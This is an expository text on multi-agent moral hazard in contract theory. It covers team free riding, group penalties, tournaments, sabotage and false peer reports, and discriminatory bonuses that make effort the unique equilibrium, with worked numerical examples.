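# Moral hazard with several interacting agents: truthful reporting as an equilibrium, and what monitoring still costs

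## What must a contract achieve when one principal hires several agents?

Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, who offers the contract but cannot see what the agent does. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, lists some everyday pairs of principal and agent: a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, a company's board and its chief executive. In each pair, the agent bears the burden of doing the job well, while much of the benefit goes to the principal. Moral hazard requires both this conflict of interest and information that only the agent has. As Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a principal who knew everything the agent knows could simply write the desired action into the contract.

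Many principals hire several agents, as when a hospital contracts with a team of physicians or a technology company hires several engineers (Feldman, 2025, *Combinatorial Contract Design*). Such a principal may see whether the patient recovers or the product works, but not who contributed what. The agents often know more because they work side by side, so the principal can ask them and make pay depend on their reports as well as on output.

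With several agents, the best course for each one depends on what the others do. The contract therefore has to make working and reporting honestly each agent's best reply when the others also work and report honestly. These strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone. But an equilibrium does not by itself deter a group. Two agents who agree to shirk together, or to tell the same lie, may both end up better off than in the equilibrium the principal intended. Laffont and Martimort warn that a principal with several agents must therefore worry about group incentives as well as individual ones.

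### The order of events

For a single agent, Laffont and Martimort use a timeline with five dates: offer, acceptance or refusal, effort, outcome, and payment. The timeline needs two more dates when there are several agents who can watch one another and talk to the principal.

1. The principal offers each agent a contract, which is a rule that fixes the agent's pay for every combination of output and reports.
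2. Each agent accepts or refuses.
3. The agents choose their actions, each without first seeing what the others choose.
4. The agents may observe something of what their colleagues did.
5. The agents report to the principal.
6. Output appears.
7. The principal pays what the contract prescribes.

The principal sets the contract first and cannot change it afterwards. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court enforces the contract, but a court can only enforce terms that depend on things it can verify. It cannot verify hidden effort, so pay has to depend on output and on the agents' reports.

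How much happens at the fourth step varies by workplace. *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* (Ma, 1988) distinguishes the case in which agents see each other's actions from the case in which nobody sees anyone else's. In the first case, the agents have the information the principal lacks, and the difficulty is getting them to reveal it. In the second, an agent who comments on a colleague's effort can only be inferring it.

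### Lying about oneself and lying about a colleague

Falsification means knowingly making a false report, and it takes two forms with different motives. In the first, an agent falsifies its own action, output or information. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts, which raised the measure used to set their pay without adding real business. An agent can also lie about private information. In a model by Laffont and Martimort, a producer with low costs can claim to have high ones to collect a higher price. The principal can deter this lie with an audit, a costly check that exposes it with some probability.

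The other form is a false peer report, in which an agent lies to the principal about what another agent did. An engineer may approve a colleague's code while knowing that it is faulty, or may accuse a colleague who in fact worked hard. The measured output may be genuine, but the principal loses the check on it. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) makes a related distinction between two ways of getting at the truth: "confession", in which an agent admits its own lie, and "ratting", in which an agent exposes somebody else's. An agent who lies about its own work usually does so for its own pay, but one who lies about a colleague may do so out of friendship, rivalry or fear, and may have no direct stake unless the contract creates one. A contract that stops agents from lying about their own work can therefore easily fail to stop them from lying about colleagues.

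A single report can also serve as both a record of an agent's own task and a yardstick for her neighbour. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026), each agent reports what she found out about her own task. Neighbouring tasks tend to have the same answer, so the principal can also use her report to judge her neighbour's. An agent who shirked has found out nothing, so her report is useless for both purposes.

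### A small example

Two agents each choose whether to work, at a cost of 1, or shirk, at no cost. Together they produce one output, which is either high and worth 10 to the principal, or low and worth 0. The probability of high output is 0.9 if both agents work, 0.5 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs. An agent who refuses the contract gets an outside option of 0. Payments are subject to limited liability, a lower bound on what an agent can be paid. Here the bound is 0, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot impose a fine. Current work, including that of Ichihashi and colleagues, often combines risk-neutral agents with non-negative wages.

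Expected surplus is the average value of output minus the cost of effort, before anyone decides how to divide it.

| Who works | Chance of high output | Expected output | Cost of effort | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| One | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

So both agents should work. The first agent to work adds 2 to the surplus and the second adds 3, so the agents are complements, meaning that each one's effort is worth more when the other also works.

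If the principal could observe effort, it would offer each agent 1 for working and nothing for shirking. An agent that works spends 1 on effort and ends up with 0, the same as if it had refused the contract. This just satisfies the participation constraint, the condition that an agent does at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. The principal pays 2 in total and keeps 7 on average. This is the first best, the best outcome possible when actions are observable.

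The agents here are indifferent between working and shirking. The usual convention is to assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Novikov (2026) calls this the benevolence hypothesis in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of two schools that study such problems. A principal who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can offer each agent 1.01 for working, which raises the total payment from 2 to 2.02.

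### What hidden effort costs with one agent

Now hide the effort, and keep only one of the two agents on the payroll, so that high output has probability 0.5 if that agent works and 0.2 if it shirks. The principal can pay only on output: an amount $h$ after high output and $l$ after low output. The agent works if

$$0.5h + 0.5l - 1 \;\ge\; 0.2h + 0.8l .$$

This is the incentive constraint, the condition that an agent does at least as well by complying as by any deviation. It simplifies to $0.3(h-l)\ge 1$. The principal must pay the agent at least 3.33 more for high output than for low output, because effort makes high output only 30 percentage points more likely.

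If fines were possible, hidden effort would cost the principal nothing. The principal could set $h = 2.67$ and $l = -0.67$. That gap is wide enough to induce effort, and the agent's average pay is $0.5 \times 2.67 - 0.5 \times 0.67 = 1$, which equals the cost of effort. Laffont and Martimort prove more generally that with a risk-neutral agent and no limit on fines, the principal achieves the first best without observing effort.

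Under limited liability, the principal cannot fine the agent, so the cheapest contract that still induces effort is $l = 0$ and $h = 3.33$, with average pay of 1.67. Effort costs the agent 1, leaving 0.67 as what economists call a rent, or pay beyond what the agent needed to accept. The participation constraint no longer matters, since an agent who cannot be fined and can shirk at no cost never does worse than 0. The principal keeps 3.33 on average, compared with 4 if effort were observable. This is the second best, the best outcome when actions are hidden.

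The loss can also come from worthwhile work that is never done. If high output were worth 5 instead of 10, effort would add 1.5 to expected output at a cost of 1, so it would still be worthwhile. But the principal would have to pay 1.67 to get the agent to work, so it does better to pay nothing and let the agent shirk.

Hidden effort is costly for two standard reasons, limited liability and risk aversion. A risk-averse agent whose pay depends on an uncertain output wants compensation for bearing that risk. The example leaves out risk aversion to keep the arithmetic short, so every loss in it comes from limited liability, which rules out fines.

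Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* calls investment in monitoring a natural remedy. Complete monitoring would restore the first best, because the principal could then penalize the wrong action directly. But full observation is generally impossible or prohibitively expensive. In the one-agent case, perfect observation would raise the principal's payoff from 3.33 to 4, so the principal should spend no more than 0.67 on it.

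### From a best choice to mutual best replies

With one agent, an action is implementable if some acceptable contract makes it the agent's best choice. Glover describes the agent in this case as facing what is essentially a decision problem. With two agents, the problem becomes a game. For example, a contract might pay each agent a bonus after high output. If the colleague works, an agent who also works raises the chance of the bonus from 0.5 to 0.9. If the colleague shirks, the same effort raises it only from 0.2 to 0.5. Whether the bonus is worth the effort may therefore depend on what the agent expects the colleague to do, so the principal cannot check one agent's incentives without assuming something about the other's behaviour.

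The standard assumption is that the others do as the principal wishes. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, extended the one-agent theory in this way, with a principal who implements the agents' actions as a Nash equilibrium. Write $u_1(\text{work}, \text{shirk})$ for the first agent's expected pay minus its cost of effort when it works and the second agent shirks, and similarly for the other combinations. "Both work" is implementable if some contract that both agents accept satisfies

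$$u_1(\text{work},\text{work}) \ge u_1(\text{shirk},\text{work}) \quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\text{work},\text{work}) \ge u_2(\text{work},\text{shirk}).$$

Each inequality varies one agent's action and holds the other's fixed. Feldman states the same test for a team of any size. Every agent assigned to work must find the effort worthwhile given that the others assigned to work do so, and every other agent must prefer to stay idle. The test has to account for free riding, since an agent whose pay depends on joint output also gets paid when a colleague does the work.

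When agents report to the principal, each agent's strategy covers both its effort and what it will report, given what it did and saw. In a truthful equilibrium, every agent reports honestly because honesty is a best reply to the others' honesty. The contract must make it unprofitable for an agent to work and then lie, to shirk and report honestly, or to shirk and then lie about it. The last case needs a separate check because a contract can rule out the first two and still leave it profitable.

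More than one combination of strategies may satisfy these inequalities. A contract under which both agents work in equilibrium may have another equilibrium in which both shirk, each because the other does. Feldman therefore treats a contract as the payments together with the equilibrium the principal intends. Novikov sets out two standards. Partial implementation requires only that the desired outcome be among the equilibrium outcomes. Under unique implementation, the principal judges a contract by the equilibrium that is worst for the principal, so the desired outcome must be the only equilibrium outcome.

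Ichihashi and colleagues find that contracts under which effort is the only reasonable outcome cost more than contracts that merely make it one equilibrium, partly because the stronger standard requires the principal to ignore some informative reports. But the weaker standard relies on the agents settling on the right equilibrium, and there is often no good reason to expect that they will. Ma showed by example that when agents cannot observe each other's actions, optimal pay rules on their own typically leave several equilibria. Halac, in *Contracting for Coordination*, therefore studies a principal who wants the highest payoff it can guarantee across all of them. That guarantee holds only if the agents decide separately. If the two agents can make a binding side agreement to shirk, they can do so even when effort is the only equilibrium.

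## How does the incentive problem change when agents affect one another and their interests conflict?

A principal who can fine a single risk-neutral agent loses nothing by not seeing that agent's effort. Fines are not enough when several agents produce one output and divide all of it among themselves. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that no rule for splitting the proceeds induces efficient effort from such a team's members. The joint output does not reveal whose effort fell short, so the team cannot know whom to penalize.

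### Sharing one output

Each agent $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$. The agents' efforts alone determine the team's output $x$. Everyone sees the output, but nobody sees a colleague's effort. A sharing rule gives agent $i$ the amount $s_i(x)$, which may be negative. The rule balances the budget if the shares always add up to $x$. Efficient effort is the combination $a^*$ that maximizes output minus the total cost of effort. Holmstrom proved that, with two or more risk-neutral agents, no budget-balancing rule makes $a^*$ a Nash equilibrium.

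There is a quick argument for this. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs each agent exactly what it adds to output, so an agent will go that far only if she personally receives the whole addition. Every agent would have to receive the whole of it, and the team has only one of it to hand out. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a fake proof, because it covers only smooth sharing rules and a team might choose a rule under which pay drops abruptly at some output. The full proof goes roughly like this:

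1. Take a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each agent could lower output by exactly $\varepsilon$ by working slightly less.
2. Output would be the same whoever did it. The pay that the rule prescribes at $x^*-\varepsilon$ therefore has to deter every agent at once, so each agent's pay must fall by at least the effort cost she would save.
3. At the efficient point, each agent's marginal cost equals her marginal product, so each would save about $\varepsilon$.
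4. With $n$ agents, total pay must fall by about $n\varepsilon$. But output has fallen by only $\varepsilon$, and under a balanced budget total pay falls by exactly as much as output.

When two agents produce output $x=a_1+a_2$ and each bears an effort cost of $a_i^2/2$, efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2, a total effort cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. If both work at this level and split the output equally, an agent who cuts her effort to 1/2 saves 0.375 in effort cost and loses only 0.25 in pay, because her colleague bears the other half of the lost output. Her colleague has the same incentive, and in equilibrium each works at 1/2, output is 1 and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. An agent with an 80% share works at 0.8, but the other then works at 0.2, and the surplus falls to 0.66.

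The same numbers illustrate the proof. If output falls from 2 to 1.9, the agent responsible has saved 0.095 in effort. Either agent could be responsible, so each must lose at least 0.095 to be deterred. Together they must lose at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1.

The solution is to let the team lose money. Suppose the contract pays each agent 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If her colleague works at 1, an agent who also works at 1 ends up with 0.5. If she works less, she gets no pay, so she can do no better than 0, by not working at all. Efficient effort is therefore an equilibrium. Both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other can earn 1 only through effort costing her 2.

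Someone has to take the output that the agents forfeit, and in Holmstrom's account the principal takes it. This explanation of why firms have owners differs from that of Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who proposed in 1972 that a boss exists to monitor the workers. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) point out in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* that monitoring doesn't explain why outside shareholders who know little about daily operations own large companies. For Holmstrom, the owner only has to be someone other than the workers and need not monitor them. He concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

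### Who keeps the penalty?

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, raised two problems with the group penalty. First, the threat is not credible without an outsider, because once output has come in at 1.9, both agents would rather cancel the contract and share the 1.9 than lose it. Second, an outsider who collects the penalty gains when the team fails. In the example, the outsider gets nothing when output is 2 and almost 2 when output falls just short, so the outsider could pay one agent 1.1 to slacken slightly and still keep nearly 0.9. That agent would also gain, while her colleague, who worked, would get nothing.

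How much this matters depends on how much is left to seize after a failure. In the earlier example, where output is worth either 10 or 0, nothing is left. A bonus of 2.5 to each agent after high output makes working a best reply when the other agent works, since $2.5\times(0.9-0.5)=1$. The principal keeps 5 after high output and nothing after low output, and so wants the agents to succeed. The drawback is that the agents earn rent. Each expects 2.25 for effort that costs 1, and the principal keeps 4.5 on average instead of the first-best 7.

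Rasmusen's own solution needs no outsider. Holmstrom's theorem assumes that agents care only about average pay. If they dislike risk, a team can deter shirking by threatening a lottery instead of throwing output away. Under what Rasmusen calls a scapegoat contract, when output is low, the team fines one agent at random and divides the output and the fine among the others, so the budget always balances. With two agents and a maximum fine of 1, an agent who shirks very slightly exchanges a certain 1 for an even chance of about 3 or −1. Her average pay hardly changes, so the threat doesn't deter a risk-neutral agent, but a sufficiently risk-averse one will work to avoid the lottery. Rasmusen proved that an efficient budget-balancing contract exists if fines can be large enough or agents are risk-averse enough.

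Larger teams have a harsher option, the "massacre" contract, which fines everyone except one randomly drawn agent, who receives all the output and the fines. Suppose three agents have produced only 3 in total, which is too little, and none can pay more than 1. A scapegoat contract leaves one agent with −1 and the others with 2 each, while a massacre leaves two agents with −1 each and the third with 5. Average pay is 1 under both contracts, but the massacre makes each agent's pay vary as much as the limit on fines allows, so it achieves efficiency whenever any other budget-balancing contract can.

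In equilibrium nobody faces these lotteries, but only because the model leaves luck out of production. If output can be low despite full effort, the massacre contract also fines teams that did nothing wrong, and Rasmusen conceded that its advantage might then disappear. The draw must also come soon after low output is observed, because every agent would prefer to cancel the lottery until the victim is chosen. After that, the winners will block any renegotiation.

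### Separate results and common shocks

When the principal sees a separate result for each agent, free riding need not arise, because the principal can pay each agent for her own result alone. The principal must still decide whether to do so or to make her pay also depend on her colleague's result. Fleckinger et al. distinguish independent pay, which ignores the colleague's result, from relative pay, which rises when the colleague does badly, and collective pay, which rises when the colleague does well.

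According to Holmstrom, an agent's pay should depend on a colleague's result if that result gives information about the agent's effort that her own result does not. It usually does so because a common shock affects both results. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, give the example of an exam of unknown difficulty. In a large class, the average score shows how hard the exam was, so a teacher can judge each student against it. They also proved that when results are independent, an agent's pay should not depend on her colleague's result. If a scheme makes a risk-averse agent's pay vary with a colleague's unrelated result, the principal can replace that variation with a sure amount that the agent values equally. The agent's incentives stay the same, and the principal pays less on average because the agent no longer bears that risk.

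A variation on the small example illustrates the gain. Each agent now has her own project, which succeeds with probability 0.5 if she works and 0.25 if she shirks. Effort still costs 1, and the principal still cannot impose fines. A common shock makes the projects more likely to succeed or fail together. It adds 0.05 to the probability of each matching pair of results and subtracts 0.05 from that of each mixed pair. The table assumes that the agent's colleague works.

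| Her result, colleague's result | Probability if she works | Probability if she shirks | Difference as a share of the first probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.42 |
| Success, failure | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.63 |
| Failure, success | 0.20 | 0.325 | −0.63 |
| Failure, failure | 0.30 | 0.425 | −0.42 |

The last column shows what Fleckinger and colleagues call incentive efficiency, the amount of incentive the principal gets per unit of average pay. They prove that, with risk-neutral agents and no fines, the principal should pay only after the result with the highest incentive efficiency. Here, the principal should pay the agent only when she succeeds and her colleague fails. The bonus has to be 8, since $8\times(0.20-0.075)=1$, and average pay is 1.6. If the principal based pay only on the agent's own result, the bonus would have to be 4 and average pay would be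 2.

When a common shock affects both projects, an agent's success is weaker evidence of effort if the other agent also succeeds, because conditions were probably easy. If the projects instead tend to move in opposite directions, the principal should pay an agent only when both succeed. If agents are risk-averse, the principal spreads pay over more outcomes, but under a common shock an agent still earns most when she alone succeeds and least when she alone fails.

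Mookherjee derived necessary and sufficient conditions for independent contracts to be optimal, for tournaments to be optimal, and for the principal to attain the first best. The condition for independent contracts is that an agent's own result is a "sufficient statistic" for her effort, meaning that her colleague's result would reveal nothing more about it. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, credits both Holmstrom and Mookherjee with this condition.

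In the same example, the principal attains the first best if the shock rises from 0.05 to 0.125. An agent who shirks then never succeeds when her working colleague fails, so if she succeeds and her colleague fails, she must have worked. The bonus is still 8 and the principal pays it one time in eight, so average pay is 1, exactly the cost of effort.

### Tournaments

A tournament is the most extreme form of relative pay, in which the agent with the better result wins the same prize whatever the margin. By the informativeness argument, it is optimal only if the ranking contains all the information about effort that the results do, and usually it does not. In the example with the smaller shock, suppose a coin toss settles ties. Working raises an agent's chance of winning from 0.375 to 0.5, so the prize has to be 8 and each agent's expected pay is 4. That is twice the cost of individual bonuses,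 partly because someone wins even when both projects fail.

Limited liability causes much of this. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that with risk-neutral agents a well-designed contest reaches the first best. In the example, the winner would receive 5 and the loser would pay 3, which keeps the gap at 8 and lowers average pay to 1. They also find that with many contestants, a penalty for finishing last motivates effort better than a prize for finishing first.

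The advantage of a tournament is that the principal needs to know little. The required prize does not depend on the size of the common shock, and if an innovation makes the work easier for everyone, the contestants all work harder for the same prize. The principal also does not need to tell good work from bad in absolute terms. Fleckinger and colleagues consider a principal who sometimes thinks both agents succeeded when both failed, which wastes individual bonuses but does not affect the ranking. With the numbers used here, the tournament becomes cheaper than individual bonuses only if the principal makes this mistake more than 62.5% of the time. A principal with that error rate would be a very poor judge of absolute performance, though a stronger common shock would lower the threshold.

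In all of these arguments, competition is a way of using information. Holmstrom (1981) wrote in the working-paper version of the 1982 article, "Competition per se is worthless." Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024), in *Luce contracts*, found a setting in which competition helps even though the agents' tasks are independent. The principal has a fixed budget for rewards and gets no value from whatever it doesn't spend.

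Suppose the budget is 1 and each of two agents chooses a probability of success $p$ at a cost of $p^2$. With individual bonuses, the principal can promise each agent only 1/2, because both might succeed, and each chooses $p=0.25$. If instead a lone success earns the whole budget and two successes split it, each chooses $p=0.4$. Competition conveys no information here, but it raises effort because a lone success no longer leaves half the budget unspent. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that when the budget is too small to make any agent's success certain, every optimal contract divides all of it among the agents who succeed.

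### Help between agents

So far one agent's effort has not affected another's result. Fleckinger and colleagues call efforts complementary when one agent's effort raises her colleague's chance of success, as when two shops sell complementary products for one manufacturer and bring each other customers. They call efforts substitutes when one agent's effort lowers that chance, as when the two shops sell the same product and take customers from each other. The agents in the earlier joint-output example were complements in a different sense, because each one's effort was worth more if the other also worked.

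When efforts are complementary, an agent's work raises her colleague's chance of success, so the colleague's success is evidence that she worked. Suppose the example has no common shock, and her colleague succeeds with probability 0.5 if she works but only 0.4 if she shirks. Both projects then succeed with probability 0.25 if she works and 0.10 if she shirks. A bonus for joint success costs the principal 1.67 on average, compared with 2 for a bonus on her own success. If her shirking instead raises her colleague's chance to 0.6, the cheapest contract pays her only when she succeeds and the colleague fails, which also costs 1.67 on average. Collective pay is therefore cheaper when efforts are complements, and relative pay when they are substitutes.

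Shan (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Research Agents*, found the same pattern in a model of multistage research. A coworker's breakthrough earns a researcher a reward when their efforts are complements and lowers her pay when they are substitutes. Either kind of interaction reduces the principal's costs, because the coworker's progress is further evidence of what the researcher did.

Collective pay also makes it less important to know who did what. Fleckinger and colleagues show that if the best contract pays only when both agents succeed, the principal loses nothing by seeing only the team's total, provided that the agents settle on the equilibrium in which both work. Free riding is therefore a smaller problem for complementary teams than Holmstrom's theorem might suggest. The theorem covers complementary efforts, but only in a team that must share out its entire output.

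Itoh studied two agents who can choose to help each other, each putting effort into both of two tasks, under pay that is linear in the two results. To get an agent to help, the principal must tie that agent's pay to the colleague's task, which exposes the agent to that task's risks. Help also makes each result a poorer measure of any one person's effort. Itoh found that the principal may want help anyway, because an agent who receives help can do less of her own task, and the last hours on a monotonous task are the hardest to motivate. For example, if effort $e$ on a task has disutility $e^2/2$ and the disutilities of the two tasks add up, an agent who puts 1 into a single task bears a disutility of 0.5, while one who puts 1/2 into each of two tasks bears 0.25.

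Relative pay discourages help, since an agent who loses money when her colleague does well won't help her. Itoh found a cut-off for the correlation between the random influences on the two tasks. The principal should pay for help when the correlation is below the cut-off, but use relative pay when it is above, because relative pay then removes so much common risk that it is better even though it gives agents reason to get in each other's way. The cut-off is higher when agents are less risk-averse and when the tasks are more alike.

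### Sabotage and false reports

An agent whose pay depends on how her result compares with a colleague's can earn more by working harder or by making the colleague's result worse. Edward Lazear analysed this problem for tournaments in 1989 and, as Itoh recounts, argued for narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's.

Suppose each of two contestants can add $e$ to her own output at a cost of $e^2/2$ and take $s$ from her rival's at a cost of $3s^2/2$. Only the difference between the outputs matters for winning, so any prize that rewards work also rewards sabotage. Let $t$ be the prize gap multiplied by the increase in a contestant's chance of winning when that difference moves one unit in her favor. She works until $e=t$ and sabotages until $3s=t$. If sabotage were impossible, the best prize would set $t=1$. With sabotage, that prize leads each contestant to produce 1 and destroy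 1/3 of the other's output, and the costs of doing both use up the remaining 2/3. Halving the prize gap gives $e=1/2$, $s=1/6$ and a surplus of 1/6 per contestant, the most that any prize can achieve here.

A false report about a colleague is sabotage that takes almost no effort. In the earlier example of two projects with the smaller common shock, the cheapest contract pays an agent 8 if she succeeds and her colleague fails. If the principal cannot see the colleague's result and has to ask the agent, she gains 8 by reporting a failure whenever both succeed. The principal then pays her 8 for every success, or 4 on average instead of 1.6. It could ignore her reports and base her pay only on her own results, which would cost 2 on average. Compared with that, relying on her reports saves the principal 0.4 on average if they are honest and costs it an extra 2 if they are not.

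Collective pay creates the opposite temptation. An agent who earns a bonus only when both projects succeed has a reason to cover up her colleague's failure. The principal links the agents' pay because each agent's result gives information about the other, but linking their pay also gives them a motive to falsify that information.

### Agents who want to win

Rivalry doesn't have to come from the pay rule, since some people want to beat their colleagues anyway. Elie and Possamaï (2016), in *Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents*, modelled a firm in which each agent runs one risky project but can also put effort into helping or harming the others. Both the principal and the agents are risk-averse. If $X_i$ is the final value of agent $i$'s project and $\bar X_{-i}$ is the average of the others, agent $i$ cares about

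$$\text{pay}_i+\gamma_i\,(X_i-\bar X_{-i})-\text{cost of effort}_i .$$

Agent $i$'s competition index, $\gamma_i$, measures how much she enjoys being ahead. If it is zero, she cares only about money and effort. The principal sees the projects' values but not what each agent did to them. The agents' efforts must form a Nash equilibrium, and Elie and Possamaï consider only contracts under which one exists.

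Suppose there are two agents and their effort is observable. One more unit of project 1 gives the principal 1 in output. Agent 1 enjoys the larger lead and will accept $\gamma_1$ less in pay, while agent 2 dislikes it and needs $\gamma_2$ more. The unit is therefore worth $1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2$ to the principal, and a unit of project 2 is worth $1+\gamma_2-\gamma_1$. If $\gamma_1=1.5$ and $\gamma_2=0$, these values are 2.5 and −0.5. The principal then wants project 2 to do badly, because each unit lost reduces output by 1 but saves 1.5 in agent 1's pay. Under the optimal contract, both agents work to raise project 1 and lower project 2, even though project 2 is agent 2's own.

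The contract that brings this about is linear in the final values:

$$\text{pay}_i=C_i+\beta_i\big[(1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X_1+(1+\gamma_2-\gamma_1)X_2\big]-\gamma_i\,(X_i-X_j).$$

The last term, in which $j$ is the other agent, deducts from agent $i$'s pay exactly the monetary value of what she gains from being ahead, so she no longer cares about the ranking. The term in square brackets gives both agents a stake in the same weighted total. The share $\beta_i$ depends on how risk-averse everyone is, and the constant $C_i$ is set so that the participation constraint is just satisfied. When effort is hidden, the coefficients become more complicated, but the optimal contract is still linear. An agent whose colleague is far more competitive may still do best by working against her own project.

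Elie and Possamaï conclude that firms gain from hiring people who differ in competitiveness and should never hire identical ones. Their two-agent formula doesn't fully support the claim about identical ones. When effort is costly enough or the projects are risky enough, there is a single best gap between the agents' competition indices, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and it is zero if the two projects are equally risky and every kind of effort costs the same. The more striking result, that a firm may pay people to wreck a project, depends on the principal knowing each agent's competition index. It also requires the competitive agent to enjoy a rigged victory as much as a real one, which is hard to believe of most competitive people. The model is more convincing on the narrower claim that, if agents care about their rank, a contract that ignores colleagues' results leaves them with a reason to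 harm each other, which the principal can remove by charging them for being ahead.

### When rivals make efficiency possible

Adding a second agent can also solve a problem that the principal could not solve with one. *Efficient Resource Allocation Contracts to Reduce Adverse Events* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies an online platform that divides a fixed flow of customer visits among sellers. Sellers can work to make adverse events, such as sales of counterfeit goods, less frequent. The platform sees the events but not the sellers' effort, and limited liability prevents it from making sellers bear the damage. Liang and colleagues call a contract efficient if the platform always allocates every visit, and incentive-compatible if it induces every seller to work all the time.

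With one seller, no contract can both keep her working and avoid wasting visits, because the platform must sometimes withhold visits to motivate her. With two or more sellers, such contracts generally exist, because the platform can move visits from the seller who had the adverse event to another seller. Some are simple enough for practical use, with each seller's income proportional to the visits she receives. The Chinese retail platform Alibaba already does something similar. It deducts points from merchants who break quality promises and makes those with few points harder to find in searches.

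In Holmstrom's model, the team had to give up output because nobody could tell who had shirked. The platform knows which seller's customer received the counterfeit, so it can penalize that seller by transferring visits to another seller, without wasting any. An efficient, incentive-compatible contract may not be the most profitable, since the platform might earn more by sometimes leaving visits unused or letting a seller shirk. The platform model also assumes that the frequency of a seller's adverse events depends only on her own effort. If sellers could plant complaints against one another, the transfers that keep each seller honest about her own goods would also reward her for lying about a rival's.

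## When are the desired actions an equilibrium, and when are they the only one?

Suppose the principal asks for no reports and pays each agent a bonus $b$ when output is high. In the example with one joint output, the probability of high output is 0.9 if both agents work, 0.5 if one works and 0.2 if neither does. The smallest bonus that makes "both work" an equilibrium is $b = 2.5$, and total expected pay is then 4.5.

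If an agent expects her colleague to shirk, her own effort raises the chance of the bonus by 0.3 instead of 0.4. At a bonus of 2.5, that increase is worth 0.75 to her, less than the 1 that effort costs. The table gives her average pay minus her cost of effort.

| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| She works | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| She shirks | 1.25 | 0.50 |

So "both shirk" is also an equilibrium until the bonus passes 3.33, where $0.3b=1$. If both agents shirk when the bonus is 2.5, the principal gets an expected output of 2 and pays out 1 of it in bonuses that reward only luck. It would have done better to offer no bonus and keep the 2.

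Talking beforehand may not help the agents much in settling on the equilibrium in which both work, even though both prefer it. Each agent gains when her colleague works, whether or not she works herself, so she has reason to promise effort in either case, and her promise reveals nothing about her plans. If she thinks her colleague will work with probability $q$, effort is worthwhile when $b(0.3+0.1q)\ge 1$. At a bonus of exactly 2.5 this requires $q=1$, so she must be certain that her colleague will work. A bonus of 3 lowers the required probability to one third, but expected pay is then 5.4 and "both shirk" is still an equilibrium.

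### Paying identical agents differently

A cheaper and more certain remedy is to reward the agents differently. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003) showed that the best contract may have to do this even when the agents are identical and all do the same thing. In the example, the principal promises one agent slightly more than 3.33 after high output and the other slightly more than 2.5.

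The agent with the larger bonus works whatever she expects her colleague to do, because her effort raises her expected pay by more than 1 even if he shirks. Her colleague can work this out, so he expects her to work, and a bonus slightly above 2.5 is then enough to make him work too. "Both work" is now the only equilibrium, and expected pay is about $0.9\times(3.33+2.5)=5.25$.

Equal bonuses would have to exceed 3.33 each to achieve the same thing, at an expected cost of 6. The unequal contract is cheaper because only one agent needs compensation for the possibility that the other shirks. Once that agent is sure to work, the other doesn't face this risk and needs no compensation for it. Which of the two gets the larger bonus is arbitrary.

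The difference can decide whether the principal wants both agents to work. With equal bonuses of 3.33, it keeps 3 on average, less than the 3.33 it would keep by employing only one agent. With unequal bonuses, it keeps 3.75. A principal that insists on both equal pay and guaranteed effort would therefore do better to dismiss one of the agents.

At exactly 3.33 and 2.5, the better-paid agent is indifferent between working and shirking when her colleague shirks, so both of them shirking is still an equilibrium. There is therefore no cheapest contract under which effort is the only equilibrium. The principal can bring expected pay as close to 5.25 as it likes without reaching it.

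The same construction works for a larger team. Let $p_k$ be the probability of high output when $k$ agents work, and let each agent's effort cost $c$. The principal puts the agents in an order and promises the $k$-th agent slightly more than

$$\frac{c}{p_k-p_{k-1}} .$$

Each agent is then willing to work as long as those before her do. If each additional worker raises the probability of success by more than the last one did, each agent in the order receives a smaller bonus than the one before. Winter proved that full discrimination, where no two agents receive the same bonus, is necessary exactly when the technology has such increasing returns.

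The risk of a second equilibrium arises when each agent's effort adds more if the other also works. Suppose instead that the probabilities of success with zero, one and two agents working are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so that the second worker adds less than the first. The principal must then pay each agent 3.33 to make "both work" an equilibrium, because an agent whose colleague works raises the probability by only 0.3. If her colleague shirks, she raises it by 0.4 and has even more reason to work. Equal bonuses slightly above 3.33 therefore make "both work" the only equilibrium, at almost no extra cost.

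Winter also found that negligible differences between agents can lead to large differences in pay. If one agent's effort costs 1 and the other's costs 1.01, the principal saves a little by making the first agent the one who works whatever the other does. Her bonus is then 3.33 and the other's is 2.53, so a 1% difference in cost produces a gap of about 32% in bonuses. Someone who inferred ability from their pay would greatly overestimate the difference between them.

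### Keeping the offers private

All this assumes that each agent knows what the principal has offered the other. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, let the principal make its offers privately. Each agent learns her own bonus and how likely she is to hold each place in the order, but not which place she holds. The principal then pays identical agents identical bonuses, and discriminating between them would cost it more than necessary.

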